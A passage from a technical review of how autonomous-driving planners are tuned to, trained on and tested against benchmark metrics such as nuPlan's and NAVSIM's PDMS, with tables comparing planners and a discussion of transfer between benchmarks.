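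| SPDM, 60 candidate paths | 91.60 | 63.66 |
| TerraZero, inputs set for each benchmark | 94.19 | 70.87 |

SPDM's best setting for one benchmark lowers its score on the other, which Wu and colleagues call a "tuning tax". They contrast this with TerraZero's single trained network. But SPDM's users can also change the number of paths without retraining, so the two planners have similar flexibility. Even when SPDM uses its better setting for each benchmark, TerraZero scores higher.

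It is unknown whether TerraZero has a tuning tax of its own. Wu and colleagues give the ranges from which they drew the weights in training, but not the values they chose for Val14 and InterPlan or how they chose them. The weights may not have mattered much on InterPlan, since they credit that result mainly to the generated hazards, which resemble the benchmark's situations.

Their separate test suggests that variety in training matters more than the source of the maps. They trained five policies on different sets of maps and tested them in other places. The policy trained on only five CARLA towns came within 0.018 of the best on a safety score from 0 to 1. In Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, a policy trained only on American maps scored as well for realism as one whose training maps included the city. Each test used about 100 scenes, so small differences mean little, and the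 experiment didn't separate the effect of random reward weights from that of other kinds of variety.

### Whether this is still tuning to the score

Running a conditioned policy on Val14 with 120 different sets of weights and reporting the highest score is tuning to the score, just as an outer-loop search is. It takes much less compute, since running 1,118 scenes of 150 steps under 120 settings takes about 20 million steps, or 2% of CaRL's tuned training run. But the less compute each attempt takes, the easier it is to try many settings and pick one that was merely lucky on those scenes. Choosing the weights on one set of scenes and reporting the score on another would avoid this.

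Choosing weights at test time can also exploit gaps in a metric. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that running a red light can be an advantage on nuPlan, which doesn't penalise it, and that a lower red-light weight makes their policy more likely to run one. Setting this weight to 0 for nuPlan could therefore raise the score while making the driving worse. TerraZero prevents this because its penalties for red lights and stop lines stayed fixed throughout training, so the policy never learned to drive without them. Designers can choose which preferences remain adjustable by fixing the other weights during training.

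Retraining on a tuned reward changes the network and may alter its skills in unintended ways. Choosing weights at test time leaves the network unchanged, so the settings for other benchmarks remain available and restoring a few numbers undoes the choice. It also can't disrupt early training the way the summed reward did in CARLA, because the policy has already learned to drive.

Changing weights at test time offers a narrower choice of behaviour than retraining does. The policy can reliably produce only behaviour that its training covered, and new weights can't add a term that the reward lacked. GIGAFLOW's comfort penalty, for example, starts at an acceleration of 3 m/s² in any direction. A user can make that penalty heavier or lighter but can't raise the threshold to the 4.05 m/s² that nuPlan allows for braking. A retrained policy could use nuPlan's exact limits.

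The same network can also drive differently when its reward weights change. If a team uses cautious weights on one benchmark and aggressive ones on another, neither score shows how well those weights would work on the other benchmark. A single fixed set of weights gives stronger evidence of general skill. Testing TerraZero on InterPlan with the weights chosen for Val14, and on Val14 with the weights chosen for InterPlan, would show how much tuning for one benchmark lowers the score on the other. Neither test would require further training.

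## Using the score itself to pick or train trajectories

A fitted reward stands in for the benchmark's formula. Running the metric's own code is more direct. A planner can run it while driving to choose between several trajectories, which are paths with a planned position for each moment. Developers can also run it during training and use a trajectory's score either as a label for a network to predict or as the reward itself.

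### Simulating candidates and driving the best

PDM-Closed scores paths while it drives. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built it on an IDM planner. It runs IDM with five desired speeds and three positions in the lane to produce 15 candidate paths. It simulates them, assuming other road users will keep their current speed and heading, and scores them with a fast copy of nuPlan's metric. The car follows the best candidate for a tenth of a second before the planner starts again, so the planner scores 2,250 candidates in a 15-second scene. If even the best candidate is about to end in a collision, the planner makes an emergency stop.

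For example, suppose a car is driving at 8 m/s where the limit is 10 m/s, and another car is pulling out of a side street. The weights are those of PDMS (5 for progress, 5 for time to collision and 2 for comfort), and progress is the distance covered relative to the furthest candidate without a serious fault. Four of the candidates might look like this:

| Desired speed | Distance in 4 s | What happens | Score |
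|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 38 m | passes just in front of the other car and fails the time-to-collision test | (5 + 0 + 2) / 12 = 58.3 |
| 8 m/s | 32 m | runs into the other car | 0 |
| 6 m/s | 26 m | lets the other car go first | (3.4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 86.8 |
| 2 m/s | 14 m | lets the other car go first | (1.8 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 73.7 |

PDM-Closed takes the third option. An IDM planner that always aims for the speed limit would take the first.

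On Val14, the plain IDM planner scores 76 in non-reactive traffic and 77 in reactive traffic. PDM-Closed scores about 15 to 17 points higher without any training. An early version of a related planner, PDM-Hybrid, won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. PDM-Hybrid adds a learned network but drives the car the same way as PDM-Closed.

Knowing the formula doesn't guarantee a high score, because the planner has to predict what other road users will do. This helps explain why PDM-Closed's PDMS is only 89.1. According to *Driving on Registers*, PDM-Closed scores 99.9 on the progress term, but 94.6 on collisions and 89.9 on time-to-collision, because the recorded cars don't always move as it predicts.

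### Teaching a network to predict the score

NAVSIM's recordings contain the exact positions of everything around the car, so during training the evaluation code can score any path the model proposes. A model that drives from camera images doesn't have those positions on the road and can't run the metric there, but a network can learn to predict the scores from the images. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) does this with a separate output, trained by its own rule-based teacher, for each aspect of good driving.

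DrivoR, the camera model from *Driving on Registers*, learns from each training scene in four steps:

1. A vision network condenses the images from four cameras into 64 short lists of numbers.
2. A generator turns these into 64 candidate paths. Training pulls only the candidate closest to the human's path towards it, so the other 63 can remain different.
3. NAVSIM's evaluation code scores all 64 candidates on collisions, drivable area, driving direction, time to collision, progress and comfort.
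4. A scorer, which receives the condensed images and the candidate paths, learns to predict these six results.

When driving, DrivoR puts the scorer's six predictions for each candidate into the PDMS formula and follows the trajectory with the highest total. On validation scenes, the model scored 80.1 with one candidate and 90.0 with 64, with no further gain at 128. With a scorer that predicted only the total, its score fell to 88.2, probably because the total is harder to learn than its parts.

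Separate predictions also let a user change the weights without retraining. Suppose DrivoR expects path A to earn 80% of full progress with a 99% chance of avoiding a collision, and path B to earn 95% with a 96% chance. Both are certain to pass every other test. The PDMS formula gives

- A: 0.99 × (5 × 0.80 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.91
- B: 0.96 × (5 × 0.95 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.94

and the car takes B. It accepts three more collisions per hundred such scenes in return for the extra distance.

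For NAVSIM version 2, the DrivoR team made the model more cautious by raising the predicted collision term to the tenth power and changing the weights for progress, time to collision and comfort to 15, 14 and 2. With these settings, path A would get 0.82 and path B 0.65. The team chose these weights on seven scenes from a set that overlaps with the navhard test set. The benchmark's designers approved this, but the navhard result is therefore not fully independent of the tuning.

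### Improving the candidates

DrivoR's generator still learns only from the human driver's path. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps DrivoR's design but uses the evaluation code to train the generator as well.

CLOVER's first stage gives the generator more example paths than the human driver's alone. For each training scene, a program produces paths with different speeds, stops and positions on the road. The evaluation code scores them, and the program keeps a varied set of good ones. Training rewards the generator for having at least one candidate close to each of these paths and one close to the human's.

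The second stage alternates between training the scorer and training the generator. The scorer first learns to predict the true scores of the current candidates. The generator then learns to produce more paths like those the scorer rates highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its previous output.

The scorer makes mistakes, so it isn't obvious that the generator should trust it. Ang and colleagues prove a simple condition under which this works. Let p be the share of good paths among all candidates and q the share among those the scorer selects. If the generator moves a fraction α of the way towards the selected paths, with an error of at most η, then the new share of good paths is at least

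p + α(q − p) − η.

In their data, 35% of all candidates had a perfect score, compared with 70% of those that the scorer rated 0.95 or higher. With α = 0.1, the share of candidates with a perfect score would rise by about 3.4 percentage points, minus the error. The scorer only has to do better than random choice, provided each update is small and accurate.

The method failed when Ang and colleagues updated the generator and scorer together instead of alternating, with PDMS falling below 10. The generator was presumably moving towards paths that the scorer overrated because its training had included nothing similar.

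The choice of target paths also affects variety. When the generator learned from the paths with the highest total scores, it scored 93.9 and its good candidates formed 6.5 distinct groups per scene. CLOVER also uses every path for which no other path is at least as good on all terms of the score and better on one. A slow, very safe path and a faster, slightly riskier one can both qualify. With these targets, the model scored 94.5 and had 8.7 groups per scene.

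*Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* leaves the networks unchanged and searches for better paths while driving. Its method, TOAD, starts from a planner's own candidates, tries variations, keeps those that the scorer rates highest and repeats the search around them. It improved results for six planners and reached a PDMS of 94.7. Results also improved on HUGSIM, a separate simulator, so the higher scores do not seem to come only from exploiting the scorer's errors, which a search this intensive could easily do.

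### Using the score as the reward

The score can also serve as a reward for a model that has already learned by imitation. *DriveFine* (Dang, Ang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a large vision-language model that writes its path as a sequence of discrete coordinates, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO. The model generates ten different paths for the same scene, and NAVSIM's code computes each path's PDMS. A path's advantage is its score minus the group's average score.

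For a group of four paths, the calculation might be:

| Path | PDMS | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth and fast | 0.92 | +0.32 |
| Slightly slower | 0.88 | +0.28 |
| Too close to another car | 0.60 | 0 |
| Off the road | 0 | −0.60 |

Training makes the first two more probable and the last one less probable, using the same kind of clipping as PPO. A penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. The group average replaces the second network that PPO needs to predict returns.

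Since the whole path gets one score, the return equals the metric. An untrained policy would learn very little from a single final score, but here imitation learning makes most paths reasonable before fine-tuning begins.

DriveFine scored 86.7 after imitation and 89.6 after GRPO. Dang and colleagues then trained an extra part of the network to revise the finished path, using the change in score as its reward. This raised the score to 90.8.

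Lian and colleagues' PaIR-Drive leaves the imitation planner unchanged and uses GRPO to train a separate network to shift a given path sideways or change the speed along it. This network starts from the human's path during training and from the imitation planner's path when driving. A learned reward model then selects the final plan.

Horizon Robotics, a Chinese maker of driving systems, used a different reward in *EponaX* (2026). For a path with progress p, comfort c and distance d from the human's path, it is

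(5p + 2c) / 7 × e^(−d).

The 5:2 ratio is the same as in PDMS, but the reward has no term for collisions or leaving the road. It relies on the policy staying close to a human driver who avoided both. A distance of 0.1 reduces the reward by about 10%, and a distance of 1 by 63%.

### What the score adds to imitation

The main argument for all these methods is that distance from a human's path is a poor measure of safety. Suppose the human passed a parked car with 20 centimetres to spare. A plan 30 centimetres further from the car is fine, while one 30 centimetres closer hits it. Imitation training penalises both plans equally, but PDMS gives the second a score of zero.

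The human's path can also be wrong. In some NAVSIM recordings, drivers turned against a signal or used the oncoming lane. Lian and colleagues applied PaIR-Drive directly to the human paths and raised their PDMS from 94.7 to 95.5. The gain was larger on scenes where the human's EPDMS was below 80, with the average rising from 50.0 to 60.8, the traffic-light term from 70.4 to 77.5 and the lane-keeping term from 46.2 to 66.5. In these scenes, the metric provided information about traffic rules that was missing from the human example.

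The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from comparing each model with a version that lacks the step:

| Model | What the step adds | PDMS without | PDMS with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR (validation scenes) | 64 scored candidates instead of one path | 80.1 | 90.0 |
| CLOVER | training the generator on scored paths | 93.7 | 94.5 |
| DriveFine | GRPO and revision | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| DiffusionDrive with PaIR-Drive | shifting and selecting paths | 88.1 | 91.2 |
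| EponaX | GRPO | 91.9 | 92.5 |

The gains are smaller for models that were already good. CLOVER's gains don't appear to be noise, since three training runs differed by less than 0.02 points. The gains for DriveFine and PaIR-Drive include the effect of extra network parts, so not all of the improvement comes from using the score.

The best results are now very close to the human reference, which most comparisons give as 94.8. CLOVER scores 94.5, DrivoR 94.6 with additional synthetic training data, and TOAD 94.7. Most of the remaining loss comes from choosing the wrong candidate. Ang and colleagues found that the best of DrivoR's 64 candidates had an average true score of 99.3, while the one it chose averaged 93.7.

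This also explains why some published scores are misleadingly high. For PaIR-Drive's 94.0 and DriveFine's 94.2, the evaluation code picked the best of six paths. No car could do this on the road, and *Driving on Registers* points out that it doesn't follow NAVSIM's protocol.

On EPDMS, the models still score well below the human. *EponaX* lists the human at 97.9 and its own fine-tuned model at 91.8. Roughly half of this gap comes from the progress term.

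### Lower comfort and less consistent plans

PaIR-Drive made DiffusionDrive's ride rougher. The comfort term fell from 100 to 94.1, which lowered PDMS by about one point. Progress rose from 82.2 to 88.3, which added about 2.5 points, so the two changes together still raised the score. But training on the score doesn't have to reduce comfort. When Lian and colleagues fine-tuned another imitation planner, Transfuser, with ordinary GRPO, PDMS rose from 84.0 to 87.9 and comfort stayed at 100. With PaIR-Drive, the same planner reached 89.7, but comfort fell to 93.1. The loss of comfort is therefore more likely to come from the way PaIR-Drive builds its paths than from the metric.

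CLOVER's varied candidates often have nearly equal scores, so the model may choose a brisk path at one moment and a gentle one at the next. PDMS doesn't measure this inconsistency, but EPDMS does with its extended comfort term (EC), on which CLOVER scored only 35.0. Ang and colleagues trained a second model by plain imitation and made CLOVER prefer candidates close to that model's path. EC rose to 75.5, which by itself should add about five points to EPDMS. The total rose by only 1.1, from 89.3 to 90.4, so the steadier choices must have lost points on other terms.

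### Training on version 1 and testing on version 2

EPDMS includes several terms that PDMS lacks, so it offers a partial check on models trained with PDMS. Dang and colleagues report that two diffusion planners, which form a path by gradually removing noise, scored significantly lower on EPDMS after fine-tuning on PDMS. They call this reward hacking and attribute it to a weak connection between the diffusion planner and the vision-language model. DriveFine, which uses discrete coordinates, gained 3.8 points on PDMS and 2.3 on EPDMS in the same kind of test.

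How far training lets a model move away from human driving may matter more than how the model represents a path. EponaX also forms its path by gradually removing noise, and fine-tuning raised its EPDMS from 91.1 to 91.8 without lowering any of the nine terms. Its reward and an added imitation term both keep its path close to the human's. DiffusionDrive gained 3.6 points of EPDMS with PaIR-Drive, but its EC fell from 87.6 to 74.0.

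DrivoR shows a more direct conflict between the two versions. Adding a second training target, a faster version of the human's path, raised PDMS from 90.0 to 90.6 but lowered EPDMS on the seven tuning scenes from 39.4 to 37.8. Longer training also raised PDMS and lowered EPDMS, so DrivoR trains for 25 passes through the data for version 1 and only 10 for version 2. Seven scenes are too few to measure the effect precisely, but a drop in EPDMS is plausible because version 2 also starts the car in awkward positions, where a fast driver has less room to recover.

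CLOVER's gain didn't carry over to these harder scenes. It beats DrivoR by 0.8 points of PDMS, but both score 48.3 on navhard.

### When the evaluation code changes

Any error in the evaluation code also affects models that people tune to its scores. The original EPDMS code did not apply the filter for human faults correctly, and the correction raised scores by two to three points without any change to the models:

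| Model | Test set | Original code | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOVER | navtest | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| DriveFine | navtest | 87.1 | 89.7 |
| DrivoR | navhard | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| ZTRS | navhard | 45.5 | 48.1 |

The correction also reversed the order of ZTRS, another planner that scores candidate paths, and DrivoR. ZTRS was slightly ahead under the original code and is now slightly behind. Comparing original scores with corrected ones can also exaggerate progress. DriveSuprim, an earlier planner, scored 86.0 on navtest under the original code. CLOVER's corrected score is 4.4 points higher, but the difference is 1.2 points when both planners are scored with the same code.

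The models here learned from PDMS or their own rewards, so this error affected only their test results. A model trained directly on the original EPDMS would have learned to avoid some faults that the benchmark no longer penalizes.

### Tests beyond NAVSIM

HUGSIM is a simulator that rebuilds real streets as photorealistic three-dimensional scenes. Unlike in NAVSIM, the model keeps driving and receives new camera images from wherever it has gone. The DrivoR team tested their NAVSIM version 1 model on 345 of these scenes without retraining it, and compared it with LTF, a camera-based imitation model:

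| | DrivoR | LTF |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM (PDMS) | 93.7 | 83.8 |
| HUGSIM, share of the road completed | 49.8 | 38.9 |
| HUGSIM score, all scenes | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| HUGSIM score, easy scenes | 73.3 | 58.9 |
| HUGSIM score, hard scenes | 18.8 | 9.8 |

DrivoR's advantage extends beyond NAVSIM. But HUGSIM's score, like NAVSIM's, combines progress with collisions, drivable area, time to collision and comfort, so it rewards much of what DrivoR's scorer learned to predict. DrivoR also has a different vision network from LTF, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the network from that of the scorer. The team fixed HUGSIM's code, which calculated the planned heading incorrectly and used inconsistent limits for comfort, and reran every model, so these numbers aren't comparable with older HUGSIM results.

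Road tests of EponaX show how little a small difference in PDMS can mean. *EponaX* compares several variants of the model on a 20-kilometre route in Shanghai, with a safety driver who took over when necessary:

| Variant | PDMS | Interventions in one lap |
|---|---|---|
| Planner uses all layers of the main network | 90.3 | 9 |
| Planner uses only the last layer | 90.2 | 76 |
| Model doesn't receive the car's current action | 90.2 | 8 |
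| Model receives the car's current action | 90.7 | 63 |

The variant that received the car's current action tended to continue it even when the traffic changed. After a stop, it moved off correctly only 13% of the time, compared with 92% for the variant without this input. Each variant drove only one lap, and the traffic varied, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to traffic alone. Horizon Robotics doesn't report a road test before and after GRPO. GRPO added 0.6 points on NAVSIM, which is close to the 0.5-point gap between the variant with 63 interventions and the one with 8.

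## Testing whether a tuned policy carries over

A planner may do well on one benchmark and badly on another because its reward is wrong or because the benchmarks differ. CARLA and nuPlan, for example, have different metrics, vehicle simulation, traffic and test situations. Any of these differences can lower a policy's score, even if its reward copies no benchmark's formula. DrivoR kept its lead over an imitation model on HUGSIM, but that doesn't show whether tuning lowered its score there, because nobody tested a version of DrivoR that had not learned NAVSIM's terms.

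### Changing one thing at a time

A useful test is to start with the benchmark the policy was trained on and change one feature at a time, restoring each feature before changing the next.

| What changes | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Metric | Score the same recorded drives with another formula |
| Vehicle physics | Replace the model of how the car responds to steering and acceleration |
| Traffic behaviour | Keep the scenes but replace IDM cars with recorded or learned ones |
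| Scenario mix | Run different scenes in the same simulator |

Every test includes both the tuned and the general-purpose policy. If both scores drop by the same amount under new physics, tuning isn't the cause. If the tuned policy's score drops more, its reward is a likely cause. A final run should change all four conditions at once, because the combined drop may not equal the sum of the separate drops. For example, a car that steers badly under new physics may also cope worse with dense traffic.

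The metric test needs no new driving. On nuPlan, a researcher could count how often each version of CaRL runs a red light, which the closed-loop score doesn't measure. The labels contain errors, but the same errors affect both versions. *V-Max* (2025), a framework for training driving policies on Waymo recordings, computes nuPlan's terms for Waymo scenes and adds a red-light check. But the same terms can behave differently on new data. The Waymo recordings contain no speed limits, so V-Max infers them from the human's driving. The human counts as comfortable in only 82% of the Waymo scenes, whereas on nuPlan the human's lowest-scoring term averages 95.9 with perfect tracking. A policy's comfort score on a new dataset is therefore hard to interpret without the human's score for comparison.

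*UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a robotics paper, provides a model for testing whether a policy carries over to different physics. Jia and colleagues trained one humanoid-robot policy per task in each of two physics engines, then ran every policy for 100 episodes in both engines without retraining. Training used different rewards in the two engines, so they scored each policy with its own training reward in both. Any change in a policy's return therefore comes from the physics. The walking policies lost less than 1% of their return. In a shuttle run, one policy lost only 2% of its return, but its success rate fell from 97% to 91%, so the return alone would have hidden most of the decline. These losses show a failure to adapt to new physics, and the test doesn't compare how well different rewards transfer.

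The choice of training scenes also affects transfer. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) trained policies on either nuPlan or Waymo scenes, then tested them on both. On Waymo scenes, the nuPlan-trained policies succeeded less often and left the road more often than the Waymo-trained ones. For two of the algorithms, the Waymo-trained policies also did better on nuPlan scenes. The paper suggests that the Waymo scenes are more diverse. A nuPlan-trained policy that fails elsewhere may therefore have overfitted to a narrow range of scenes rather than to a metric.

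The policy's inputs also have to stay the same, and on Waymax they often differ between papers. *Waymax* (2023) gives its own planners map points from all the paths that belong to the route. Among the imitation policies it compared, the one with these points followed the route much better and had fewer collisions and departures from the road. *Unlocking Efficient Vehicle Dynamics Modeling via Analytic World Models* (2025) gave a policy inputs that reveal more, either the heading needed to reach a future position of the human driver or the human's last recorded position. Both improved performance, and the paper notes that more such information brings the task closer to following a given path. If a policy receives the human's final position on Waymax but has to choose its own lanes in CARLA, a lower score in CARLA may be due to the missing information rather than a poorly chosen reward.

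### Two rewards on two benchmarks

The CaRL results fill only part of the grid needed to measure a cost of tuning:

| Reward | nuPlan Val14, non-reactive | CARLA longest6 v2 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 91.25 after 500 million steps | 64 after 300 million steps |
| Tuned to nuPlan | 93.87 after 1 billion steps | worse in preliminary runs, no score published |

A complete experiment would measure the missing score and train policies with each reward for the same number of steps, using the same network and mini-batch size and several random seeds per reward.

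The second column can show the result of either of two tests. Retraining in CARLA with the tuned reward tests whether the reward transfers, and the tuned CaRL reward reportedly failed this test. Running a nuPlan-trained network on another benchmark without retraining tests whether the policy transfers. InterPlan is the easiest second benchmark for this because it runs in nuPlan's simulator.

Only scores in the same column are comparable, because each benchmark has its own scale. Suppose the general-purpose policy scores 91 on Val14 and 60 on the second benchmark, and the tuned policy scores 94 on Val14. The meaning of the three extra points then depends on the tuned policy's other score:

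| Tuned policy on the second benchmark | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 63 | The tuned reward trains a better driver |
| 60 | The gain is limited to nuPlan but costs nothing elsewhere |
| 52 | Tuning has a cost |

The drop from 91 to 60 reveals nothing about tuning, since the general-purpose policy has it too.

The number of training runs determines how small a drop in score the experiment can detect. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, and each reward has n runs, the standard error of the difference in mean scores is s√(2/n). CaRL's final CARLA runs had a standard deviation of 2 points. With that spread and five runs per reward, the standard error is 1.3 points, so a drop of 2.6 points is only twice the standard error. For a one-point drop to be twice the standard error, each reward would need 32 runs.

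Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) show in *Sim2Signal* how to change the objective while keeping almost everything else the same, though they study traffic lights rather than cars. They trained signal controllers in one simulator and tested them in another that stands in for the real world. They first calibrated the two simulators so that the same controller produced similar travel times in both, differing by 0.3 to 19 seconds. Then they introduced one mismatch at a time, in what the controller observes, how its actions take effect, how traffic moves or what counts as success.

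For the last of these, they scored the controllers on a hidden objective, a weighted sum of costs. One version gave carbon dioxide emissions four times the weight of queues. Another did the same for near-collisions. Since a score on the new objective can't be compared with one on the old, Al Rafi and colleagues measured regret:

regret = return of a controller trained on the hidden objective − return of the transferred controller.

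Regret was positive on all ten road networks and under all four hidden objectives, meaning that controllers trained on the wrong objective did worse than a comparison controller trained on the one used for scoring. This result also supports tuning a controller to the objective it will be scored on. The study did not include a general-purpose reward, so it cannot show whether a less specialised controller would lose less. It also used only one random seed.

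Applying the regret test to driving would mean training a third policy on a reward copied from the second benchmark's metric and measuring how far both nuPlan policies fall short of it. Al Rafi and colleagues tried three methods for correcting the reward, and two did worse than leaving the controller unchanged, so adjusting a reward after a failed transfer isn't a reliable remedy.

*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) comes closer to the driving grid. It took policies trained in CARLA with three reward designs and changed their observations and controls in the same way. All three kept driving, but their success rates on ten test routes fell to between 20% and 27%. One travelled furthest and had more severe collisions, while another had the best safety profile. The loss comes mainly from the new observations and controls, because it affected all three rewards. The study doesn't compare a reward copied from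 a metric with a general-purpose one, and each transferred result comes from a single trained policy.

A first test would take less compute with a reward-conditioned policy, because its reward weights can be changed without retraining. Distelzweig and colleagues changed the weights of such a policy one at a time. Reducing the collision weight to a tenth raised the share of scenes with an at-fault collision from 3.7% to 4.9%. Removing the comfort penalty raised comfort violations from 0.62 to 5.12 per episode. To test transfer, the same network could drive on both benchmarks, once with nuPlan's weights and once with general-purpose weights. This would measure the effect of choosing weights at test time, but not how training with a fixed reward affects what a policy learns.

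### Harder scenes

In May 2026, Distelzweig and colleagues released BehaviorBench, a set of tests for planners in unfamiliar scenes and traffic. It connects nuPlan to PufferDrive, a much faster simulator in which they trained a policy by self-play for 100 billion steps. They rewarded the policy only for reaching a goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They tested the policy and the rule-based planner PDM-Closed in reactive traffic on Val14 and InterPlan. InterPlan has 80 hand-designed scenes in eight categories, with some IDM cars more cautious or assertive than usual.

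| | PDM-Closed, Val14 | PDM-Closed, InterPlan | Self-play, Val14 | Self-play, InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total score** | **92.1** | **41.7** | **67.2** | **42.1** |
| No at-fault collisions | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| Minimum progress | 99.1 | 81.3 | 99.1 | 81.3 |
| Driving direction | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.1 | 61.3 |
| Time to collision | 93.8 | 90.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 |
| Progress | 90.3 | 44.9 | 92.3 | 69.6 |
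| Comfort | 94.7 | 93.8 | 39.2 | 11.3 |

The individual terms of the score suggest that PDM-Closed's 50-point drop comes from its inability to change lanes, rather than from its use of a copy of nuPlan's metric to choose paths. It still drives comfortably and in the right direction, but covers only half as much of the expected distance. All its candidate paths follow the current lane, so if a stopped vehicle blocks that lane, none of them is good and even a perfect scoring formula would not help. This design suits Val14's mix of scenes, which seldom require a lane change.

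Some of the drop may also come from how InterPlan computes its total. Under nuPlan's formula, PDM-Closed's InterPlan terms give a weighted average of 78.9. Its failures on collisions and minimum progress could remove at most 27.5 points, leaving at least 51.4, but the published score is 41.7. InterPlan must therefore apply a further deduction or weight its scenes differently.

On Val14, the self-play policy's weighted average is 17.6 points below PDM-Closed's. Nearly all of that gap comes from time to collision and comfort, which the benchmark counts but the policy's reward leaves out. A reward closer to nuPlan's metric would probably have helped, as it did for CaRL.

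Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the self-play policy surpasses PDM-Closed on InterPlan, but it leads by only 0.4 points. Each of the 80 scenes is worth about 1.25 points, so a better result in a single scene could reverse the order. Despite their similar scores, the two planners drive very differently. The self-play policy covers more distance, but it often drives against traffic and almost never passes the comfort test.

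### How much interaction Val14 measures

Distelzweig and colleagues claim that Val14 "barely measures interactive or negotiation capabilities". Their main evidence is that PDM-Closed scores 92 by following its lane and checking for collisions, without accounting for how other cars might respond to it.

This shows that a planner can score well without negotiating, though poor behaviour around other road users can still lower its Val14 score. The self-play policy often came too close to them and lost about ten points in the time-to-collision term alone. Anticipating other vehicles probably also accounts for part of PDM-Closed's 15-point lead over a plain IDM planner.

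Wu and colleagues' results support a narrower version of the claim. Their TerraZero policy beat a rule-based planner with 15 candidate paths by 2 points on Val14 and by 29 on InterPlan. Val14 barely distinguishes a good planner from one that can also handle blocked roads and unusual hazards. But TerraZero had the highest score on both benchmarks, so a policy can do well on Val14 without giving up performance on harder scenes.

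A more direct test of the claim would be to run Val14 again with the other road users hidden from the planner. If the score barely changed, Val14 would hardly depend on interaction. A second test could rank the Val14 scenes by how much the recorded vehicles affected one another and compare planners on the top tenth. BehaviorBench has a suitable measure for this ranking, based on crossing paths, short times to collision, and braking or swerving near other vehicles.

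The claim that PDM-Closed "clearly surpasses" CaRL on Val14 holds only for CaRL's general-purpose version, since the tuned one scores higher than PDM-Closed.

### Unfamiliar traffic

To vary the traffic, Distelzweig and colleagues selected 1,000 Waymo scenes with much interaction and ran each planner among several kinds of road user. A drive scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise its score depends on lane alignment, lane position and comfort. The self-play policy did best among copies of itself:

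| Surrounding traffic | Self-play policy | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 59.5 | 29.2 |
| IDM cars | 45.1 | 24.1 |
| Recorded traffic | 37.1 | 20.7 |
| Cautious learned drivers | 40.1 | 8.4 |

Part of the drop occurs because some traffic is harder for any policy. PDM-Closed never trained with any traffic, yet it also scored 5 points lower among IDM cars than among self-play cars. The self-play policy lost 14 points, which leaves about 9 that may reflect overfitting to the traffic it trained with. The relative losses are closer, at 24% for the self-play policy and 18% for PDM-Closed.

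Collision rates are stronger evidence. The self-play policy caused almost no collisions among copies of itself at any stage of training, but its collision rate among IDM cars was about ten times as high and didn't steadily improve over 100 billion steps. Cars that learn together can come to rely on each other to brake or move aside in a particular way, and IDM cars don't have these habits.

Distelzweig and colleagues repeated this test with a more complex reward that also covered qualities such as comfort and lane alignment. They used the same network design and number of training steps for both rewards, so the experiment resembles the missing grid, with two kinds of traffic in place of two benchmarks. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic was even larger with the complex reward. The reward may therefore affect transfer. However, the result shows overfitting to traffic behaviour,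 and it doesn't measure any harm from tuning to a benchmark because neither reward copied a benchmark's metric.

Their hybrid planner is closer to a case of metric tuning. It normally drives like PDM-Closed, but when every candidate path scores zero, it takes the self-play policy's preferred actions, simulates each for one second and chooses among them using BehaviorBench's scoring formula. In the interactive scenes with IDM cars, the hybrid scored 57.1, compared with 24.1 for PDM-Closed. On InterPlan, the scores were 43.2 and 41.7, a difference of little more than one scene. The large gain didn't carry over to a benchmark with another metric, but the scenes and the vehicle simulation changed too, so we can't tell whether the scoring formula was the cause. Testing the same hybrid with a different formula for choosing actions would help isolate the formula's effect.

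### Whether NAVSIM scores predict driving in CARLA

Wang and colleagues asked whether planners that do well on NAVSIM's four-second test also do well when they drive continuously in CARLA. They collected published results for 15 planners and found eight with complete scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the planners in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

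PDMS and Bench2Drive's Driving Score had a correlation of 0.90, and only three of the 28 pairs of planners changed order between the two scores. An older measure, the distance between the planned path and the human's, had no significant correlation with the Driving Score across seven planners.

Among the separate NAVSIM terms, Wang and colleagues found progress to be the best predictor and collisions the weakest. This order depends heavily on one planner, SafeDrive, which ranks third in PDMS but only fifth in the Driving Score. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores without SafeDrive gives a different order:

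| NAVSIM measure | All eight planners | Without SafeDrive |
|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Progress | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Drivable area | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| At-fault collisions | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Without this planner, staying on the drivable area predicts the Driving Score slightly better than progress does. The collision scores of all eight planners lie between 97.8 and 99.5, so a few scenes can change their order. Comfort is at least 99.9 for every planner, so it can't predict the Driving Score.

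Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's lower rank to excessive caution, which they say leads to penalties for slow driving and running out of time. Their data make this doubtful, because SafeDrive's NAVSIM progress score (84.3) is higher than those of VADv2 (82.3) and Hydra-NeXt (81.8), both of which beat it in CARLA. The CARLA scores also follow Bench2Drive's protocol, under which slow driving doesn't directly lower the Driving Score.

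Differences in the planners' networks, sensors and training data also limit the comparison. A planner with a better vision network, for example, may do well on both benchmarks whatever its training objective. The same model's Driving Score can also vary by about five points between runs. The study doesn't compare each planner with an untuned version, so a high correlation doesn't rule out harm from tuning. A high correlation is still evidence against the idea that a high PDMS comes only from exploiting NAVSIM's formula.

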